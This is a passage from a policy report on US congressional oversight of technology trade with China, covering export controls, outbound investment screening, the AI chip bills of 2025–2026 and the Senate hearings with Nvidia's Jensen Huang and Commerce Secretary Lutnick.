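BIS had limited means for that. Its budget in 2024 was about $191 million to license and police exports to the whole world. In July 2024, Kendler asked the committee to support more funding, while acknowledging that it was not an appropriations committee. She also asked Congress to renew the Defense Production Act, which BIS uses to make companies answer confidential surveys about their products and supply chains. The answers help BIS decide what to control.

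The full committee could claim one direct effect on export law. Brown and Pat Toomey, the ranking member until January 2023, had worked to extend BIS's authority to exports that would help foreign military, intelligence and security services. Congress made this change in the defence authorisation act of December 2022. Nineteen months later, on the morning of Kendler's testimony, BIS proposed rules to carry it out.

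The printed records of the February 2023 and July 2024 hearings together include witnesses' replies to written questions from seven senators. The seven include Brown and Scott, who sat on the subcommittee as leaders of the full committee, but not Warner or Hagerty, who led the subcommittee itself. Warner also chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee from 2021 to January 2025, which gave him another place to work on Chinese technology.

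### Screening American investment in China

Controls on chips did not stop Americans from investing in the companies that wanted to buy them. In 2021, Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Cornyn proposed that the government review American investments in China that might weaken critical American industries. The House put a version of the proposal into its own chip subsidy bill, the America COMPETES Act, in February 2022. At the Estevez hearing that summer, while negotiators from the two chambers were working on a joint text, Brown and Toomey both spoke against including the review, according to SIFMA. The subsidies became law in August without it, but with a narrower condition that barred recipients from substantially expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years.

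The full committee held a hearing on the proposal in September 2022. Casey and Cornyn argued there that the United States was screening Chinese investment coming into the country but ignoring American investment going out.

The security argument mainly concerns the help that investors provide besides money. A well-known venture fund can help a start-up recruit engineers, find customers and attract other investors. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that American investors took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, or about 17% of all such deals. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, including money from other investors in the same rounds.

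In February 2023, Clay Lowery, who had overseen CFIUS at the Treasury, urged caution about the proposal, which some people called a "reverse CFIUS". He warned that any such system had to "minimize the opportunity for politicizing foreign transactions" and keep to national security. Warner responded with the complaint that "we are just playing whack-a-mole", according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a group that lobbies for American manufacturers. A week later, he introduced the RESTRICT Act with John Thune, a South Dakota Republican. The bill would have let the Commerce Department review foreign technology such as TikTok under one system. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee instead of Banking.

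By May 2023 the Biden administration was preparing to act on outbound investment without Congress. The full committee heard from four officials, including Kendler and Paul Rosen, the Treasury's head of investment security, according to SIFMA's *Countering China* (2023). Democrats pressed them for details of a possible executive order. Federal Financial Analytics' *Senate Banking Targets China’s Crypto, Data Controls* (2023) records Hagerty only as agreeing to join a planned bill on data.

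President Biden signed the order that August. It covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The Senate had already voted 91 to 6 for a weaker scheme from Cornyn and Casey, which would have required investors to notify the Treasury but still let them go ahead. The House would not accept it, and the final defence authorisation act left it out. At the start of the January 2024 hearing, Brown accused the House of blocking several of the committee's priorities (Brown 2024, *National Security Challenges*).

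One opponent in the House, Patrick McHenry, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Financial Services Committee, preferred to sanction named Chinese companies. At a January 2024 hearing of one of the committee's subcommittees, Republicans argued that a new screening system would be expensive and take too long to set up, while Democrats praised Biden's order, according to SIFMA's *Better Investment Barriers* (2024).

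A sanctions list is easier for investors to use because they can look up a company's name, while the Treasury's scheme requires them to classify each start-up themselves. But a list will usually miss a year-old company with no known military customers, and venture funds are most likely to invest at that stage. The Treasury tried to limit the burden on investors by exempting most purchases of publicly traded shares and some passive stakes in funds, including those of up to $2 million.

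Critics also said that export controls already made investment controls unnecessary. This argument is fairly convincing for chip factories, because the October 2022 rules bar Americans from helping advanced ones in China at all. It is much less convincing for Chinese companies that develop AI models, which may train on chips they bought legally or rent abroad. An American investor can give these companies money, advice and introductions without exporting anything that needs a licence.

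A better objection to screening is that American money may no longer matter much. American venture investment in China fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to the data company PitchBook, before any outbound rule existed. China's government also has large investment funds. Screening is therefore unlikely to leave Chinese AI companies short of money, and the case for it depends on the value of the expertise and contacts that American investors provide.

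Congress nearly enacted outbound screening in December 2024, when its leaders put it into a spending agreement. After Trump and Elon Musk attacked the agreement, the leaders dropped screening from the shorter bill that passed. The Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025 under the 1977 emergency powers act. That March, Cornyn and Cortez Masto introduced a new bill to put screening into law, and in July a House Financial Services subcommittee held another hearing, *U.S. Policy on Investment Security* (2025).

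The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act finally passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. It combined the two approaches, so the Treasury can forbid investments in specified technologies or require notice of them, and the president can impose sanctions on particular companies. The law added hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing to the three original fields, and extended the programme beyond China to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Investors will be able to ask the Treasury in confidence whether a deal is covered. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write the new regulations, and the existing rule applies until they replace it.

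Congress wrote the outbound screening programme into the Defense Production Act. This gives the programme the same status as CFIUS within the Banking Committee. It also gives the subcommittee a claim to oversee the programme, which the subcommittee lacked while the programme depended on emergency powers.

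## AI chips in the 119th Congress, 2025 to December 2026

The subcommittee has held no known hearings under Hagerty and Kim. The Senate Banking Committee's *Hearings* page lists two subcommittee hearings between September 2025 and early December 2026, one on housing and one on fair access to banking, both outside this subcommittee's jurisdiction. The subcommittee may have held a hearing between January and August 2025.

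The full committee has taken up subjects in the subcommittee's jurisdiction. In March 2026 it held a hearing on renewing the Export-Import Bank, and in December it questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls. As of June, PolicySoup listed no bills before the subcommittee.

Members did much more on AI chips as individual senators than through the subcommittee. Banks and Ricketts led bills on chips, Warren used a legal power to demand government records, and Kim worked with senators of both parties.

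### The argument over sales to China

The Trump administration has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the scale BIS introduced in October 2022, more than three times the original limit of 4,800. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000, and the administration has not allowed its sale to China.

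Huang's main argument for selling is that the United States benefits when the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology. According to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*, he has said that shutting Nvidia out of China would surrender the world's largest semiconductor market to Chinese products that can now do much of what Nvidia's chips do. Engineers who learn Nvidia's software tend to keep buying chips that run it, and sales in China help pay for the next generation of products. A ban would also leave Huawei without its strongest competitor at home. But Huang accepts some limits. In his written testimony to the full committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

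The White House denies that it has been lax. Its spokesman Kush Desai said the administration had "implemented the most rigorous export control regime in modern history", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The Biden administration had also let Nvidia sell some chips to China.

Critics reply that every H200 gives Chinese developers more computing power, and that the United States cannot easily control who uses a chip once it is in China. Nvidia has said the Chinese military has not bought its chips. The New York Times reported, in an article cited by Talking Points Memo, that the military had been openly seeking them since 2019, but this does not show that it obtained them. Warren objects partly because she wants Congress to set the policy by law, instead of leaving it to talks between the administration and Beijing in which technology executives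 take part.

So far the H200 licences have mattered less than either side's argument implies. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Sales that small can have added little to China's computing power, and they did little to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Those developers still wanted Nvidia's chips, and in November they were trying to rent more Nvidia-powered computing outside China before Washington tightened the rules, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

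### Subsidiaries, front companies and rented computing

A Chinese company can get around a ban on shipments to China by having a subsidiary in Malaysia buy the chips. In spring 2026 BIS clarified that such sales need a licence. Banks and Kim then urged the administration to also tighten the rules for contract chipmakers such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), according to *Senators Urge Tightening of Rules on Chip Contract Manufacturers* (2026). Experts were still worried about front companies, which a licence rule for known subsidiaries does not catch because they hide their links to the real buyer.

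Warren raised a version of this problem in a 23 July letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Huawei had used a front company to order what may have been millions of advanced chips from TSMC. BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The rule requires contract chipmakers to presume that an advanced chip needs an export licence unless they have made certain checks.

Warren argued that the administration had accidentally undermined this rule. The presumption applies only where the destination has a licence requirement, and for much of the world that requirement came from another Biden measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it. It promised a replacement but had not issued one by July 2026. Warren wrote that TSMC could therefore once again make advanced chips for unvetted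 intermediaries in third countries. The legal reasoning is plausible, but the letter did not show how many chips, if any, had reached China this way. It cited reporting that the gap "may be allowing an unknown number" through.

Warren invoked a clause of ECRA to get the records, quoted in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). The clause requires the Commerce Department to hand over information obtained under the export regulations when the chair or ranking member of a committee "or subcommittee" with jurisdiction asks for it. Either Hagerty or Kim could therefore make the same demand without a vote or the other's consent. But ECRA forbids members to disclose companies' confidential information unless the full committee decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest.

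Renting chips is harder to control than buying them because export controls traditionally apply when goods, software or technology cross a border or change hands. A Chinese developer who rents time on a server in Singapore never takes possession of the chip and exchanges only data with the data centre.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies and other restricted parties from using advanced American chips remotely. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it "an important step", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule depends heavily on cloud companies knowing their customers, because whoever signs the contract may be reselling the computing time.

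### The bills

Six bills have dominated the debate in this Congress. Members of the subcommittee led four of them in the Senate.

| Bill | Main sponsor | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Jim Banks | Passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the defence bill; left out of the final law |
| SAFE Chips Act | Pete Ricketts | No known vote |
| AI Overwatch Act | Jim Banks in the Senate, Brian Mast in the House | Expected in the new defence bill |
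| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton | Expected in the new defence bill |
| Match Act | Pete Ricketts | Expected in the new defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Mike Lawler, in the House | Passed the House in January 2026 |

The GAIN AI Act would have given American customers priority for scarce chips. Before selling an advanced chip to China, a company would have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and was not offering the Chinese buyer better terms. Warren supported the bill, while Nvidia lobbied against it. On 3 December 2025, as negotiators were settling the defence bill, Huang met Trump and, separately, the Banking Committee's Republicans behind closed doors, according to Fortune (2025). The final text of the defence bill, released days later, did not include the GAIN AI Act. The meetings may not have been the reason, since the White House had its own objections.

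Ricketts and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act on 4 December 2025. The bill would have required the Commerce Department, for 30 months, to refuse export licences for any chip more powerful than those China could already buy. Four days later Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which the bill would have blocked.

The AI Overwatch Act applies the same idea with a higher limit. It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The H200 would still be available case by case. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 in January 2026 would also treat chip sales somewhat like arms sales, requiring the administration to notify that committee and the Senate Banking Committee of certain licences and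 giving Congress 30 days to block them. If that provision survives, the full Banking Committee will have a formal role in individual licensing decisions for the first time.

Cotton, who no longer sits on the Banking Committee, wrote the Chip Security Act to deal with smuggling. It would require a way to check an exported chip's location and would make exporters report diversion or tampering. One method is to send the chip a signal from a server at a known location and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The test would expose a chip that was meant for Malaysia but had gone to Beijing, provided the server was close to the approved site and the chip was switched on and connected.

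The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, found two practical weaknesses in that version. Commerce could choose periodic inspections instead of electronic checks, and a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can return the chips before they arrive. Commerce could also take up to a year to introduce the requirement.

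The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter in September urging Congress to keep Cotton's bill out of the defence bill. The signatories argued that even an appearance of greater government control over American technology would weaken foreign buyers' trust and put them off. That is a real commercial risk, though buyers already accept American restrictions on where they can resell the chips, and Nvidia has since promoted its own location-checking system.

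Ricketts's Match Act, which Kim co-sponsors, covers chipmaking machines. The Commerce and State departments would first ask allied governments to stop their companies from supplying chipmakers in China and other adversary countries. If an ally refused, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's equipment. The bill would also restrict maintenance, according to Reuters, so machines already in China could gradually become less useful. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. In the 1990s, the usual argument against American export controls was that buyers could get the same goods from other countries. The Match Act is meant to overcome that problem by compelling foreign suppliers to follow the American controls.

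The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22, would give Commerce explicit authority over rented computing. The November rule overlaps with the bill, but a future administration could repeal a rule more easily than a law, and a company could challenge the rule in court by arguing that renting out a computer is not an export.

Congressional leaders began moving three chip measures into the annual defence bill in July 2026, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bill then stalled until after the elections. In September Kim and Warren joined the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, to demand votes during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

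Tim Scott did not back the measures until 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, summarising a Bloomberg report, described Scott's approval as the last one needed. In July 2024 Scott had complained about what chip controls cost American companies.

### Jensen Huang before the full committee

Huang declined an invitation to the full committee's June 2026 hearing on AI, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026). By December he was under much more pressure to appear. The US government suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips, of helping China obtain restricted ones. US officials also reportedly suspected a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, though Beijing has denied that she is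 a spy.

On 3 December Huang was the only witness at *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, a hearing of the full Senate Banking Committee. Scott told Nvidia to preserve all its records on the matter. Warren accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied to the American people" to justify selling chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

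Huang admitted to Scott that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said this happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers and those companies had supplied data centres.

Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, including to customers who may have links to China's military. Huang replied that these users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was "a real problem for the world, for us". His answer fairly describes how the business works, but it weakens the assurance that the Chinese military has not bought Nvidia's chips, because a military laboratory could rent them instead.

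Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any buyer it thought was diverting them to China or was going to. He also said he had not believed that Megaspeed was doing so, and that he had never given the former executive confidential information. Under the export regulations, however, a seller can be liable without being certain of diversion. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and investigators may infer it from a company's disregard of warning signs. The warnings Nvidia received, and what its staff did about them, therefore matter more than Huang's beliefs.

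Banks accused Huang of dismissing national security warnings, according to PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026). Ricketts told Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say", and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. Scott and Warren said they were open to the subpoenas. Katie Britt of Alabama, who is not on the subcommittee, challenged Huang over sales of older chips. He defended such sales, provided the government permitted them.

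Kim also raised private testimony that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, had given House members the day before. Lotz and Pantazi reported that, by Kim's account, Teter said he had direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before they were published and had shared drafts with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. Companies often advise governments on technical rules, but showing unpublished drafts to the Chinese firms those rules might restrict would be much more serious.

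House members from both parties doubted Nvidia's safeguards after Teter's interview. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of export compliance, while Teter said it "really wasn't him", according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). By the time Huang testified, Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, along with a board committee on national security and export controls. Huang promoted Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's system for checking chips' identity and location, but acknowledged that some customers and countries might refuse it.

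Nobody proved at the hearing that Megaspeed had diverted chips or that Nvidia had broken the law. A Justice Department official said that day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Some senators may be reluctant to rely on that assurance because Huang testified that Trump had called him twice during his brief absence as chief executive in November, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

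### The Lutnick subpoena

The senators also wanted to know why the government had not acted sooner. According to Lotz and Pantazi, administration officials had come to believe that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was delaying action against Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that his department and others had agreed to put the company on a restricted list, but that Commerce "has the pen".

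On 19 November the full committee was planning an early December hearing with Lutnick and Kessler. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Scott to have Bessent questioned alongside them, and Scott said he would be happy to arrange it, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026).

Lutnick then backed out of a public hearing set for 10 December (Faisal, 2026, *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing*). After Scott threatened to compel him, he agreed to a sworn, transcribed interview on 17 December and said he looked forward to "clearing the air" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to 'clearing the air' on Nvidia on 17 December*). He finally accepted a public hearing for the same date.

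Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who is leaving the Senate in January, did not want to rely on that promise. At the end of Huang's hearing he proposed a subpoena, and the full committee approved it by voice vote without audible opposition. The motion lets Scott issue the subpoena on his own if Lutnick fails to appear. Scott has not yet issued it, although the headline *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick* (Carter, 2026) suggests otherwise.

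Maria Cantwell of Washington, the ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked for her committee and Banking to hold the hearing jointly, according to the committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026). She wrote that China was getting advanced chips through sales the Commerce Department had approved as well as through smuggling. Banking has the stronger claim to jurisdiction over export controls, but the Commerce Committee oversees much of the rest of Lutnick's department.

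### The next Congress

Democrats will control both the Senate and the House from January 2027. In November, Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the Banking Committee, was already calling Warren "Chairman". Any chip bill that has not become law before January will expire. The defence bill is therefore the best chance for the three measures in it. Republican support is broad enough that Congress might be able to override a veto, according to Talking Points Memo.

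The parties have not announced the subcommittee's next leaders. Kim is an obvious candidate for chair because he is the current ranking member, but Van Hollen and Cortez Masto have more seniority, and Warner led the panel when Democrats last held the Senate. Hagerty could return to his old post as ranking member. The next ranking member can demand export records from the Trump administration under the clause that Warren used in July.
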